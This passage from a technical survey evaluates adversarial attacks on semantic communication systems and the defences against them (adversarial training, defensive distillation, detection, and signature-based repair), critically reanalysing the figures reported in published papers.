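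In *Robust Semantic Communications with Masked VQ-VAE Enabled Codebook*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) extended the design with a loss that pushes the codebook vectors apart, a module that gives less weight to features that perturbations tend to activate, and a masking rule that more often drops the patches where perturbations concentrate. Against weak perturbations, accuracy rose as the system masked less of the picture. With the perturbation limit at 0.016, accuracy peaked when the system masked half.

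That limit is about 4 of 255 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. In simulations on CIFAR-10, a white-box attacker, who has the target's weights, left the full defended system with 68.7% accuracy at that limit. Accuracy fell to 9.5% for a comparison model based on a Transformer and 8.2% for one based on ResNet, a common image network, no better than guessing among ten classes. The gap was much smaller when attackers did not have the target's weights. Perturbations designed on the Transformer left the defended system at 82.3% and the ResNet at 67.2%, while those designed on the ResNet left the defended system at 85.3% and the Transformer at 75.3%.

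These figures do not isolate the effect of training, because the defended system also differs in its masking and codebook. The codebook lookup has no usable gradient, so Hu and colleagues copy the gradient across it unchanged. An attacker who uses the same approximation may miss a better attack, a problem covered in the later section on adaptive testing. Hu and colleagues also tested a single over-the-air perturbation that worked on many images without knowledge of the message. It did less damage than altering the source, and adversarial training made no obvious difference to its effect.

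The claimed bandwidth saving is also overstated. Hu and colleagues count 196 radio symbols per picture, against 53,760 for JPEG compression with a half-rate LDPC code. But the JPEG count is based on pictures enlarged to 224 × 224 pixels, whereas CIFAR-10 pictures are 32 × 32. Even uncompressed, the original pixels would fit into 12,288 symbols with the same code and modulation. The figure of 196 also leaves out the error-correcting code, which would double it. With both corrections, the system saves about 97% compared with sending uncompressed pixels, rather than 99.6%, and would save less compared with a good compressor.

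### Keeping the features close together

Adversarial training can also use the features instead of the final answer. Kang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Semantic Communication in Vehicular Metaverses*, simulated roadside servers that send features of traffic signs and number plates to passing cars. Their attacker poses as a supplier of camera images and queries the server's training interface, which returns the features of any picture. The attacker then alters a picture to move its features as far as possible from the original's.

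The defence, semantic distance minimisation, does the reverse:

$$L = L_{\text{task}}(s) + \lambda \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(s), f(s')\big).$$

Here $f$ is the semantic encoder and $s'$ is an altered picture, which the trainer finds in ten steps by maximising the distance. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The first term rewards correct answers on clean pictures, and the second rewards features that change little under attack. Kang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 for traffic signs and 0.1 for number plates. The method suits their network because each car trains its own small model on the server's features, so one stable encoder can help every car.

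On German traffic signs in 43 classes, the attack cut the undefended system's accuracy by 40%. The defended system did better under attack and lost about 5% accuracy on clean pictures. As a control, Kang and colleagues trained another copy on pictures with random noise added, which gave weaker protection and lost 13% on clean pictures. This is evidence against replacing adversarial examples with random noise to save computation, at least for classification. The previous section's favourable result for noise training came from image denoising, where the added noise resembles what the network already has to remove.

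### SemMixed: training against radio attacks

Nan and colleagues applied the training attack to the radio signal instead of the source. Their system, MobileSC, sends images over a simulated Rayleigh channel to a receiver that classifies them. They trained the system against two perturbation generators, SemAdv and PGM. SemAdv turns a random number into a perturbation without seeing the message. It is designed to make the receiver misread one chosen class, such as birds, while still reading the others correctly. Another term in its objective keeps successive perturbations different from each other, which makes them harder to recognise. PGM, which Bahramali and colleagues designed for links that carry ordinary data, damages messages of every class.

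The training method, SemMixed, works as follows:

1. Train MobileSC on clean images. Nan and colleagues found that starting from scratch with strong perturbations might not help.
2. Train the SemAdv and PGM generators.
3. Go through the training images in batches, and leave every other batch clean.
4. Add a perturbation from SemAdv or PGM, chosen at random, to each of the remaining batches. For SemAdv, pick the target class at random as well, so that the training covers every class.
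5. After each batch, clean or attacked, update MobileSC's weights to lower its reconstruction and classification losses.

On one graphics card, training took about three hours for MobileSC, three for SemAdv and four more for the adversarial training.

Nan and colleagues tested the system at an SNR of 10 dB and a PSR of −4 dB. Without the defence, SemAdv cut accuracy on the target class by 17 points on MNIST, 18 on CIFAR-10 and 60 on a ten-class selection from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Other classes lost less than 10 points. Nan and colleagues rightly report each class separately, because a 60-point loss in one class out of ten lowers average accuracy by only six points.

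SemMixed restored average accuracy on MNIST to nearly 100% under both attacks. On CIFAR-10, accuracy remained about 5% below that of the unattacked system. Copies trained against only one of the generators did well against that generator's attack but gave weak protection against the other. SemMixed came close to the better of these copies under either attack.

This is good evidence that mixing attacks widens protection, but only to the attacks in the mixture. No test used a third attack that was absent from the training of every defended copy. The published algorithm also updates only MobileSC's weights and not the generators, so it never finds new perturbations for the changed model. MobileSC may have learned to ignore only what these particular generators produce. An attacker could respond by training a new SemAdv against the defended system, and an engineer needs to know how well the defense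 protects against that.

The effect on image quality is less clear. Nan and colleagues report that adversarial training improved PSNR under attack, but that it brought no further gain in image quality in their comparison with an LDPC-coded link.

### How imperceptible is a −4 dB attack?

Nan and colleagues call SemAdv imperceptible, partly because it changes the reconstructed picture so little, but the perturbation is large at the receiver's antenna. At a PSR of −4 dB, it has $10^{-0.4}$, or about 40%, of the signal's power, four times as much as the noise at an SNR of 10 dB. Together, the perturbation and noise have about half the signal's power, so the SNR would fall from 10 dB to 3 dB if the receiver treated both as noise.

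Fading can weaken a signal by that much, so a low SNR alone would not prove an attack. But fading lowers the signal power, whereas an attacker adds power on top of the noise. A receiver that knows its normal noise level could often tell the difference, even if the perturbation has the same statistics as Gaussian noise. The attack is therefore "imperceptible" to someone who sees only the output image, but not to a receiver that monitors its radio. The defence's results at −4 dB also concern a strong attacker, so weaker attacks need separate tests.

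### Where to harden a text system

*Where to Defend?*, from September 2026, gives the most detailed account so far of how the injection point matters. It uses DeepSC, which passes a sentence through several representations before transmission. The embedding turns each word into 128 numbers, the Transformer encoder uses the surrounding words to produce 128 new ones, and the channel encoder compresses these to 16.

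They first attacked only the embedding, and compared training on examples from FGSM, PGD and a method that scales the whole gradient to a fixed length. All three restored much of the lost quality. The third sometimes did worse under strong attacks, which the researchers attributed to its different measure of perturbation size.

Then they used PGD to attack the output of each of the three stages in turn, and trained separate models against attacks at each point. Half the training loss came from clean sentences and half from attacked ones. The attacker could change each number by up to 0.3. They simulated both Gaussian and Rayleigh channels, and used debates from the European and British parliaments. Here are the results for the European debates over the Gaussian channel at 9 dB:

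| Trained against attacks on | BLEU, no attack | BLEU, embedding attack | BLEU, encoder attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| Embedding | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Encoder output | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.64 |

Several entries come from adding the reported changes to rounded scores, so the last digit is approximate.

Training against attacks on the encoder output raises BLEU under the same attack from 0.10 to 0.64. However, it lowers BLEU on clean sentences by 0.26, and when the attacker targets the embedding instead, the system scores 0.444 lower than an undefended one. On the British debates, that last loss was 0.587. Training against attacks on the embedding raises BLEU under the encoder attack by 0.615, more than the 0.537 gained by training at the encoder. The embedding is the better place to train in every column of the table.

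This is probably because a perturbation at the embedding passes through all the later stages, so the whole chain learns to handle its effects. Training at the encoder output never exposes the earlier layers to an attack. But the benefit does not extend to every later stage. Under an attack on the channel encoder's output, the embedding-trained model scored 0.073 below the undefended one, close to its usual shortfall on clean inputs. That fits Fallahreyhani and colleagues' finding that training on source images does little against radio waveform attacks. The earlier layers determine the shape of a perturbation that passes through them, whereas an attacker on the channel can choose any shape.

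The researchers also trained a joint model, with separate perturbations at the embedding and the encoder output in every batch. It kept most of the encoder-trained model's gain and avoided much of that model's failure under the embedding attack. Joint training takes extra work, so an engineer should first compare the joint model with the one trained only at the embedding, which already protects both points.

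The effects were much smaller over the Rayleigh channel. Encoder training gained 0.155 under the matching attack and lost 0.066 under the embedding attack. Fading had already distorted the sentences, so neither the attacks nor the defence could change them as much.

Whether training is worth the loss of quality on clean messages depends on how often attacks happen. If training lowers quality by $C$ on a clean message and raises it by $G$ on an attacked one, it raises average quality only when the attacked share of messages exceeds $C/(C+G)$. For embedding training, that share is 12% under the encoder attack and 37% under the embedding attack. Encoder training needs 33% even under the attack it was designed for. Average quality understates the value of the defence, since an attacker will pick the messages that matter most, but a permanent defence can still lower average quality considerably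 on a link that attackers rarely target.

The BLEU scores may understate how much meaning is lost, because the study uses the version that counts only single words. A sentence with the right words in the wrong order can score 1, and a 25-word sentence that loses only the word "not" scores about 0.96.

### Predicting the weak point

The study also offers a cheap way to find the most vulnerable stage before attacking anything. Write $Z_j$ for the numbers at stage $j$. An FGSM step at that stage raises the loss by about

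$$s_j = \varepsilon \,\|\nabla_{Z_j} L\|_1,$$

where the norm adds up the absolute values of all the slopes. This is the sum that gave a rise of 0.78 in the earlier example with 784 pixels. The researchers call $s_j$ the damage budget. It needs only one gradient computation on clean sentences.

The budget ranked the three stages correctly, with the encoder output largest, the embedding next and the channel encoder smallest. The attack at the channel encoder lowered BLEU by only 0.04. A random ranking would be correct one time in six, so this result is encouraging but weak evidence. The budget also ignores curvature, so a model whose loss is flat at the clean input but steep just beyond it would look safer than it is.

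### How far the layer-wise results carry

The attacker in this study works inside the transmitter. The researchers suggest it could be a tampered firmware module or a hostile program that shares the device with the encoder. Publicly released weights would help such an attacker prepare the perturbation, but injecting it still requires access to the device. Someone with that much access could often replace the whole sentence. Small changes make sense mainly if the attacker has to get past other checks, or can alter numbers in memory but not the text. The study doesn't cover discrete changes, such as an outsider swapping words.

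The channel-encoder attack is the closest to what a radio attacker could do, because its perturbation passes through the same channel as the signal. The system scales its transmitted numbers to an average power of 1. If the perturbation is added after this scaling, a change of 0.3 in each number has a power of 0.09, which gives a PSR of −10.5 dB. This is weaker than the noise the model has already learned to handle, which has a power of 0.126 at an SNR of 9 dB. The attack's failure is therefore little evidence of how the model would handle stronger radio attacks. The researchers credit the compression to 16 numbers with limiting the damage, but the small perturbation may explain much of the result.

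The effect of a 0.3 limit depends on the scale of the numbers at each stage. If an engineer multiplies the encoder's outputs by ten and divides the next layer's weights by ten, the system behaves exactly as before, but a change of 0.3 to those outputs does about a tenth of the damage, and the damage budget also falls to a tenth. The ranking of stages therefore holds for this particular model and this absolute limit. A fairer comparison would set each limit relative to the typical size of the numbers at that stage, much as PSR does for a radio signal. The number of values also matters. In the 40-word frames used here, an attacker can change 5,120 numbers at the embedding or the encoder output, but only 640 after the channel encoder.

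With a fixed limit, training can also lead an encoder to spread its outputs further apart, where the architecture allows it, so that a change of 0.3 becomes harmless. Such an encoder might react more sharply to small changes in its input, which could help explain why it fails under the embedding attack. The researchers list this amplification among the explanations still to test.

The defended scores may also be too high, because training and testing both used PGD with a step of 1 and a limit of only 0.3. With these settings, the projection leaves each number in the perturbation at +0.3 or −0.3 after every step. The attack can therefore try only extreme values, and it may jump back and forth without settling on the most damaging combination. The researchers chose the large step to apply the full budget every time, but the result is closer to repeated FGSM than to ordinary PGD. Their first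 experiment used a step of 0.1, and a rerun of this one with similarly small steps would be a simple check.

### When the defended model stops answering

Adversarial training failed most seriously when the researchers replaced DeepSC's text decoder with a classifier that decides whether a review is positive or negative. They used two standard datasets, SST2 and YELP, with about 781 test sentences each. Undefended models classified 83% to 88% of sentences correctly. After adversarial training at the embedding, the encoder output or both, accuracy was 49% to 50% even without an attack, because the models had learned to give the same answer to every sentence.

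To confirm this, the researchers divided the distance between the encoder's average representations of positive and negative sentences by the spread within the groups. The ratio was between 1.6 and 3.4 in the working models and below 0.001 in the collapsed ones.

The loss function may explain the collapse. A model that always gives both answers a probability of one half has a loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.69, with or without an attack. Suppose a working classifier has a loss of 0.4 on clean sentences and 1.5 on attacked ones. With equal weights, its training loss is 0.95, so the optimiser can reduce the loss by making the model ignore its input and always give the same answer. The loss from a constant answer is much higher when there are more possible answers: 2.3 for ten equally common classes, 3.8 for 43, and 9.9 for a uniform guess among 20,000 words. That would explain why text reconstruction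 survived the same training, and why the image and traffic-sign systems described above show no such collapse. The researchers expect that four or more classes, or an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 or less, would avoid it, but have not tested either.

Measuring only the drop in accuracy under attack makes a collapsed model look perfectly robust, because its accuracy does not change. Clean accuracy and the spread of answers across classes reveal the collapse, so both are worth checking throughout training. Starting with weak attacks and gradually strengthening them may also help, as it has in work on image classifiers.

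Only the models trained at the channel encoder still worked, with clean accuracy between 84% and 89%. But nearly all the danger in this task came from attacks on the embedding, and against these attacks the models did worse than undefended ones, by 5 to 11 points on SST2 and about 31 on YELP. None of the four training schemes produced a working classifier that was harder to fool through the embedding.

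## Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation uses only ordinary data, unlike adversarial training, which needs attacks to train on. The engineer trains a classifier twice and changes how it turns its scores into probabilities. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) reported in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* that this cut an attack's success rate on handwritten digits from 95.89% to 0.45%. Within a year, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that distilled classifiers were still vulnerable to attack. Surveys of semantic communication nevertheless list the method as a defence.

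### The procedure

The last layer of a classifier gives each class a score, or logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}.$$

$T$ is the temperature, and ordinary classifiers use $T = 1$. Raising it brings the probabilities closer together, and lowering it pushes them towards 0 and 1, but the class with the highest logit always stays first. The procedure has four steps:

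1. Train a network, the teacher, on the usual labels with a high temperature, such as $T = 20$.
2. Run each training example through the teacher at the same temperature and record the probabilities. These are the soft labels. A badly written 7 might get 60% for "7" and 40% for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same design, the student, on the soft labels, again at the same temperature.
4. Use the student with $T = 1$.

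Defensive distillation requires one extra training run and does not increase running time. In Papernot and colleagues' tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points.

They expected robustness for two reasons. Soft labels contain information about which classes resemble each other, which should discourage the student from giving overconfident answers. And if the logits stay the same, a higher temperature makes the probabilities less sensitive to small changes in the input. They expected the trained weights to keep this smoothness after the temperature returned to 1, but said this needed further analysis.

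The main test used an attack that makes large changes to a few input values, at most 112. It was run on 100 images from each dataset, with each of the nine wrong classes as the target in turn.

| Training temperature | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, then reported that the method also stopped FGSM.

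### Why the gradient vanishes

Suppose a soft label gives 95% to "7" and 5% to "1", ignoring the other digits. The first probability is 19 times the second, so the student matches the label when $(z_7 - z_1)/T = \ln 19 \approx 2.94$. At $T = 20$, the logits must differ by 58.9. When the engineer sets $T$ back to 1, this gap stays the same, and the probability of "1" drops to $e^{-58.9}$, or about $2.7 \times 10^{-26}$.

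An attacker who wants the student to misread the 7 follows the gradient of the loss. With two classes and the usual loss, $L = -\ln p_7$, the gradient at $T = 1$ is

$$\nabla_s L = -\,p_1 \nabla_s (z_7 - z_1).$$

The tiny probability $p_1$ multiplies the whole gradient. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, so in exact arithmetic it would still work. But at $T = 100$ the same soft label needs a gap of 294, and $p_1$ is about $10^{-128}$. The 32-bit arithmetic common in neural networks cannot represent a positive number below about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero and FGSM has no sign to use. Papernot and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 at $T = 100$, 7,908 of the 10,000 test images had an average gradient below $10^{-40}$, compared with 8 for the undefended network. They took this as evidence that the student was smoother.

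However, the student's answer depends only on which logit is larger, so it changes when the gap between them reaches zero. A network trained at $T = 1$ needs a gap of only 2.94 to give the same 95%. If the most damaging perturbation narrows that gap by 1.5 per unit of size, the answer changes at a size of about 2. A student trained at $T = 20$ can match the soft labels by making all its logits 20 times larger. Its gap is then 58.9, but the same perturbation narrows it by 30 per unit, so the answer still changes at a size of about 2. The image is as easy to misclassify as before, although the attacker can no longer use the loss to find the perturbation.

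### How Carlini and Wagner defeated it

In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) measured this growth in the logits. The sum of their absolute values averaged 5.8 in an ordinary MNIST network and 482 in one distilled at $T = 100$. The argument that a higher temperature makes a network smoother assumes fixed logits, so it fails when training enlarges them to compensate.

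Carlini and Wagner divided the student's logits by $T$ before applying the softmax, which restores a usable gradient. They also simplified how Papernot and colleagues' attack chooses pixels. The modified attack produced the chosen wrong answer for 96.4% of MNIST images, changing about 36 of the 784 pixels on average. Against an undistilled network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed an average of 45 pixels. The comparison shows no protection from distillation, but it does not prove that distillation makes a network weaker, because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

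A month later, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced the Carlini–Wagner attack mentioned earlier. For a target class $t$, one version minimises

$$\|\delta\|^2 + c \,\max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

The second term pushes the target's logit above all the others. The attack searches for the weight $c$ that gives the smallest successful perturbation. Setting $\kappa$ above zero makes the target's logit exceed the others by a margin. The objective does not use the softmax, so the temperature cannot make its gradient vanish.

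This attack and two variants, which measure the size of the perturbation differently, succeeded on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image tested at $T = 100$. The 100% figure says little by itself, because Carlini and Wagner counted a success however large the change had to be. The size of the perturbations is better evidence. For randomly chosen targets, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the averages were:

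| Dataset and measure | Undistilled | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, total (Euclidean) size | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, largest change to a pixel value | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, total (Euclidean) size | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, largest change to a pixel value | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner call the benefit marginal. On CIFAR-10, the attacker needed a perturbation about 80% larger, but it was still tiny. Its total size was 0.60, which would change each of the 3,072 values in a picture by less than 3 of 255 brightness levels if spread evenly. On MNIST, the distillation temperature had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the size of the perturbation needed, even though raising the temperature had steadily reduced the success of the older attack.

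They also attacked the distilled network without using its gradients. They built adversarial examples on an ordinary network, raising $\kappa$ so that it misclassified them with high confidence, and then tested them on the distilled network. At $\kappa = 40$, nearly all of them succeeded, whereas $\kappa = 20$ was enough between two undistilled networks. Distillation again made the attack somewhat harder, but a black-box attacker with a substitute model could still succeed.

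*Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that much simpler attacks, including a targeted gradient-sign method, can also get past the defence. Papernot and McDaniel accepted that attackers could evade the original method and proposed a variant in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017). The variant's training labels combine the correct class with the first network's uncertainty, estimated by running that network several times with some randomness.

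### What carries over to semantic communication

Defensive distillation requires a softmax, so whether it can be used depends on the receiver's output. A DeepJSCC decoder that reconstructs images outputs pixel values, and its squared-error loss has no temperature to raise. A student network could learn to copy a teacher network's pixels, but this would not make the gradient vanish as it does in a classifier. Papernot and colleagues acknowledged that extending the method beyond classification is "not trivial", because it needs a substitute for the probabilities.

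A receiver that classifies traffic signs has a softmax, as does a text decoder such as DeepSC's, which chooses each word from a vocabulary, so an engineer could distil either one. But a white-box attacker can target the logits directly, because they come before the softmax, whether the attack alters the source or the radio signal. Distilling a text decoder would also take much more data than distilling the sign classifier. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, the soft labels for a 40-word sentence contain 800,000 probabilities.

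The closest evidence for text comes from *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples* (Soll, Hinz and colleagues, 2019), which distilled small classifiers for news articles and film reviews at temperatures from 10 to 40. The attack deletes, inserts or replaces words, starting with those with the largest gradients. It succeeded 98% of the time against the undefended networks and 96% to 98% of the time against the distilled ones. Distillation also lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 3 percentage points on news and 6 to 10.5 on reviews. The defence may have failed because the attack uses gradients only to rank words, and shrinking all the gradients together doesn't change the ranking. These networks classified text without sending it over a channel, so the study did not test attacks on a radio signal.

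Distillation can also make a receiver's confidence less informative. On CIFAR-10, Papernot and colleagues averaged the network's confidence over all test images, counting wrong answers as zero. At $T = 20$ this average was 81.06% and accuracy was 81.39%, so the network was on average 99.6% confident when it was right. If it is nearly as confident when it is wrong, a receiver that requests a retransmission when confidence is low will rarely request one. Dividing the logits by $T$ would restore the spread of probabilities, and an attacker can use the same step to restore the gradient.

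No published work appears to test defensive distillation in a semantic communication system. *Semantic Communication Networks Empowered Artificial Intelligence of Things* (Wang, 2024) lists it among current defences and cites *Rethinking Wireless Communication Security in Semantic Internet of Things* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022). That paper mentions the method in one clause and cites only Papernot and colleagues' experiments on images. Neither survey mentions that Carlini and Wagner defeated it. A more recent overview of defences, by Fallahreyhani and colleagues, does not include the method.

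### The closest wireless test

The closest experiment concerns channel estimation, in which a receiver uses known pilot symbols to estimate the channel gain $h$. Many semantic receivers also need this estimate, but the task doesn't involve meaning. In *Defensive Distillation based Adversarial Attacks Mitigation Method for Channel Estimation*, Catak, Kuzlu and colleagues (2022) simulated 256 transmissions with MATLAB's 5G tools, at SNRs from 0 to 10 dB, and kept a fifth of the data for testing. The teacher was a three-layer convolutional network with 23,533 parameters. The student and an undefended network trained for comparison each had 6,977.

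They ran five standard attacks on the undefended network and the student. Their "attack success ratio" is the share of the error under attack that the attack added, averaged over the test inputs. This differs from the attack success rate used elsewhere. At a ratio of 0.9, the error is ten times its normal level.

| Attack | Budget $\varepsilon$ | Undefended | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.5 | 0.289 | 0.066 |
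| PGD | 3 | 0.905 | 0.066 |
| FGSM | 0.5 | 0.216 | 0.003 |
| FGSM | 3 | 0.690 | 0.096 |
| Carlini–Wagner | None | 0.066 | 0.008 |

PGD with the largest budget raised mean squared error from 0.028 to 0.317 for the undefended network, but only from 0.028 to 0.029 for the student. The student was also slightly more accurate without an attack.

This is a large improvement, but the PGD results suggest that the attack failed to find the student's weaknesses. The PGD ratio stays at 0.066 while the budget grows sixfold, and at $\varepsilon = 3$ the one-step FGSM does more damage. A working PGD attack should do at least about as well as FGSM within the same limit. Two other iterative attacks show the same plateau. Catak and colleagues themselves say that distillation defeats the standard attack objective by reducing gradients to zero. Hidden gradients are a common fault in tests of defences, and a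 later section on adaptive testing discusses them.

Catak and colleagues report no attack adapted to the distilled estimator. Carlini and Wagner designed their attack to break distillation in classifiers through the logits, which a channel estimator does not have. The attack also barely harmed the undefended network here, so it was too weak to test any defence. A simple first check would be to build perturbations on the undefended network, which is the same size as the student, and add them to the student's input.

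It is also unclear whether this was defensive distillation in the original sense. The student was less than a third of the teacher's size, and Catak and colleagues do not report a temperature. They give the softmax formulas, but softmax outputs are positive and sum to one, while the real and imaginary parts of a channel gain can be negative.

The attack budgets are hard to interpret as well. In the data sample the paper prints, no value exceeds 1. If that sample is typical, changing every input value by 3 adds a perturbation with about 20 times the signal's power. The student's error rose by only 8% under such an FGSM attack, which is implausibly little for a receiver that relies on its input. The attack code may have limited the perturbation in a way the paper does not describe.

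### Distillation to shrink a model

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues popularised distillation as a way to make models smaller, and that is still what the word mostly means in semantic communication. A large teacher model is used to train a small student that can run on a phone or sensor. Model extraction works in much the same way. In *Large-Scale Model Enabled Semantic Communication Based on Robust Knowledge Distillation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a compact semantic encoder to match the features that a large model extracts, then trained the system to handle channel noise. In simulations on CIFAR-10, the system had about 94% fewer parameters than the teacher and kept 95.86% of its performance at an SNR of 25 dB. At −10 dB, it did much better than the teacher. "Robust" in the title refers to random channel noise, and these results do not show how the smaller encoder would respond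 to an adversarial example.

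## Detecting and cleaning adversarial inputs

Adversarial training and distillation change the model before anyone uses it. An engineer can also check or clean each message as it passes through the system. This adds work to every message, but it can protect a network that its owner cannot retrain, and an alarm warns the operator of a possible attack. (Finding poisoned samples before training is a different task, which the next section covers.)

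### Where a detector can sit

A detector gives each message a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The detector's location in the system determines what it can measure.

| Place | What it can measure | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Source input, before the semantic encoder | Unusual pixels or words; features that shift sharply after a slight blur | Changes to the features or the radio signal |
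| Received signal, before the semantic decoder | Power, noise statistics, feature values unlike those in training | A doctored scene that yields ordinary features |
| Decoded output | Disagreement between decoders, low confidence, conflict with earlier frames or other sensors | A wrong result that looks natural and fits its context |

A detector that checks only the source sentence would miss the attack on the encoder's output in *Where to Defend?*, and one that checks the quality of the output picture would have trouble detecting SemAdv, which barely changes the picture.

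Monitoring the received power takes little computation, but *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (2026) assumes that a realistic attacker limits their power to avoid this check and imitates channel noise to get past pattern detectors. At an SNR of 10 dB and a PSR of −20 dB, the attack raises the total received power from 1.10 to 1.11 times the signal power. This is an increase of 0.04 dB, and ordinary fading changes the total far more. Even a receiver that could measure the noise separately would find it only 0.4 dB higher than usual.

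After an alarm, the system can reject the message, ask for it again, repair it or switch to another model. Resending helps against a radio attacker who cannot interfere with every transmission, but a doctored road sign produces the same wrong features each time. Rejecting messages lets an attacker block the link just by triggering alarms. Repairing them or switching models keeps messages flowing, but usually takes more computation or lowers quality.

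### How often an alarm is right

Suppose an attacker alters one frame in 10,000, and a detector catches 95% of attacked frames and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. A million frames contain 100 attacked ones, of which the detector catches 95. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean frames, so only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or 0.9%, are right. In general, if $q$ is the share of frames attacked, $d$ the detection rate and $a$ the false-alarm rate,

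$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{qd}{qd + (1-q)a}.$$

For half its alarms to be right, the detector could flag only about one clean frame in 10,500. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, recommend that researchers report at least the detection rate at 1% false alarms. That is a useful common standard, but a link that attackers rarely target needs a much lower false-alarm rate if people are to act on the alarms. At 1%, a video link with 30 clean frames a second would produce about 18 false alarms a minute.

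Automatic responses can tolerate more errors. Resending every flagged frame would add only about 1% to the traffic. Alarms are also more reliable during an active attack. If the attacker alters one frame in ten, 91% of the same detector's alarms are correct. Waiting for several alarms in a row helps too. If an attack starts at one frame in 10,000 and lasts for three frames, and errors on different frames are independent, three alarms in a row are correct about 99% of the time. The real figure would be lower because successive video frames look alike, so an error on one frame will often recur on the next.

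### Switching models: ROME-SC

A false alarm costs less when the system responds by relying on a different classifier. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ROME*, designed such a system, also known as ROME-SC, for classifying images sent over a radio link. To limit the accuracy that adversarial training costs on clean and weakly attacked images, they combined several classifiers:

1. Train a perturbation generator to play the attacker. Like SemAdv, it works without seeing the message, but it also takes the power limit as an input, so one generator can produce attacks of many strengths.
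2. Train an ordinary classifier, then three more versions of it against attacks in successively higher power bands.
3. Train a detector on clean and attacked signals. It takes the received signal and the class probabilities from all four classifiers, and estimates how likely each of four levels is: no attack, or an attack in one of the three bands.
4. In use, run all four classifiers and average their probabilities, giving the most weight to the classifier that matches the likeliest level.

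If the detector gives two neighbouring levels similarly high scores, the two matching classifiers share most of the weight, so mistakes near a boundary do little harm. The paper describes the detector's output as probabilities but applies a softmax to it to get the weights, which needs checking before anyone rebuilds the system. If the output is already a set of probabilities, a detector that assigns one level a probability of 1 gives the matching classifier only 48% of the weight and each of the others 17%.

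Zhou and colleagues simulated the system on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with PSRs from −15 to −1 dB. At −7 dB, the generator cut the undefended classifier's accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing. They also varied what the attacker and defender knew. In the ideal case, the defender has the attacker's generator and trains on it. In the general case, the attacker knows only the ordinary classifier, and the defender trains on PGD. In the worst case, the attacker knows every model and trains a new generator to cause errors in both the combined answer and the detector at once.

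In the worst case at an SNR of 7 dB, the detector identified the right level 62.22% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 70.91% on MNIST, compared with 25% for guessing. These averages mix false alarms, missed attacks and confusion between power bands, so they cannot go into the base-rate formula. The new generator also misled all four classifiers about equally, so switching between them would gain little. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 dipped noticeably between −9 and −4 dB.

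ROME-SC did better than SemMixed and two other defences in a direct comparison, but the attacks came from a generator trained only on the ordinary classifier. ROME-SC may not keep its lead against an attacker who knows the whole system. Its extra networks bring the total to 13.75 million parameters, about three times as many as the encoder and a single classifier need. Classifying an image took 33 microseconds on a powerful graphics card, about twice as long as with that simpler system, and would take longer on a phone.

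### Repairing the message: SignDeepSC

In *SignDeepSC*, Alhaj, Tajeddine and Sarieddeen (2026) repair every message without first checking it for an attack. They extend DeepSC by sending a short summary of each sentence, the semantic signature, over a separate channel, which they assume the attacker cannot reach.

1. The transmitter encodes a sentence of up to 30 words as 128 numbers per word. A small attention network summarises all of these in one signature of 128 numbers, which a channel encoder compresses to 16.
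2. Both ends derive a 16-bit number from the signature by comparing pairs of its values. The transmitter uses this number to shuffle the word features before sending them, and the receiver uses it to restore their order.
3. The receiver splits the signature into eight parts. At every layer, the decoder looks up the parts relevant to each word and blends them into the received features. A learned gate sets the proportions.

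During training, the system often replaces the main signal with noise so that the decoder learns to rely on the signature. The additions increase parameters by 9% and bandwidth by 3.3%.

Alhaj and colleagues simulated attacks that change each transmitted value by up to 0.7. If the signal has an average power of 1, as is usual in DeepSC, this corresponds to a PSR of about −3 dB, a very strong attack. The table gives BLEU scores, calculated on groups of up to four words, over a Gaussian channel at 12 dB. SemRECT is an earlier repair method that uses a generative network and runs a separate optimisation for each sentence.

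| System | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSC | 0.739 | 0.070 | 0.033 |
| DeepSC with adversarial training | 0.659 | 0.184 | 0.093 |
| SemRECT | 0.764 | 0.200 | 0.145 |
| SignDeepSC | 0.833 | 0.278 | 0.278 |

SignDeepSC has the highest score in every column, but at 0.278 its sentences are still badly damaged. Over a Rayleigh channel, its score under PGD was 0.237, with a sentence similarity of 0.646. The similarity figure can make the output look better than it is, since a severely degraded version of the system with a BLEU of 0.004 still had a similarity of 0.456. The adversarially trained system was also at a disadvantage in the comparison, because its training used changes of only 0.1.

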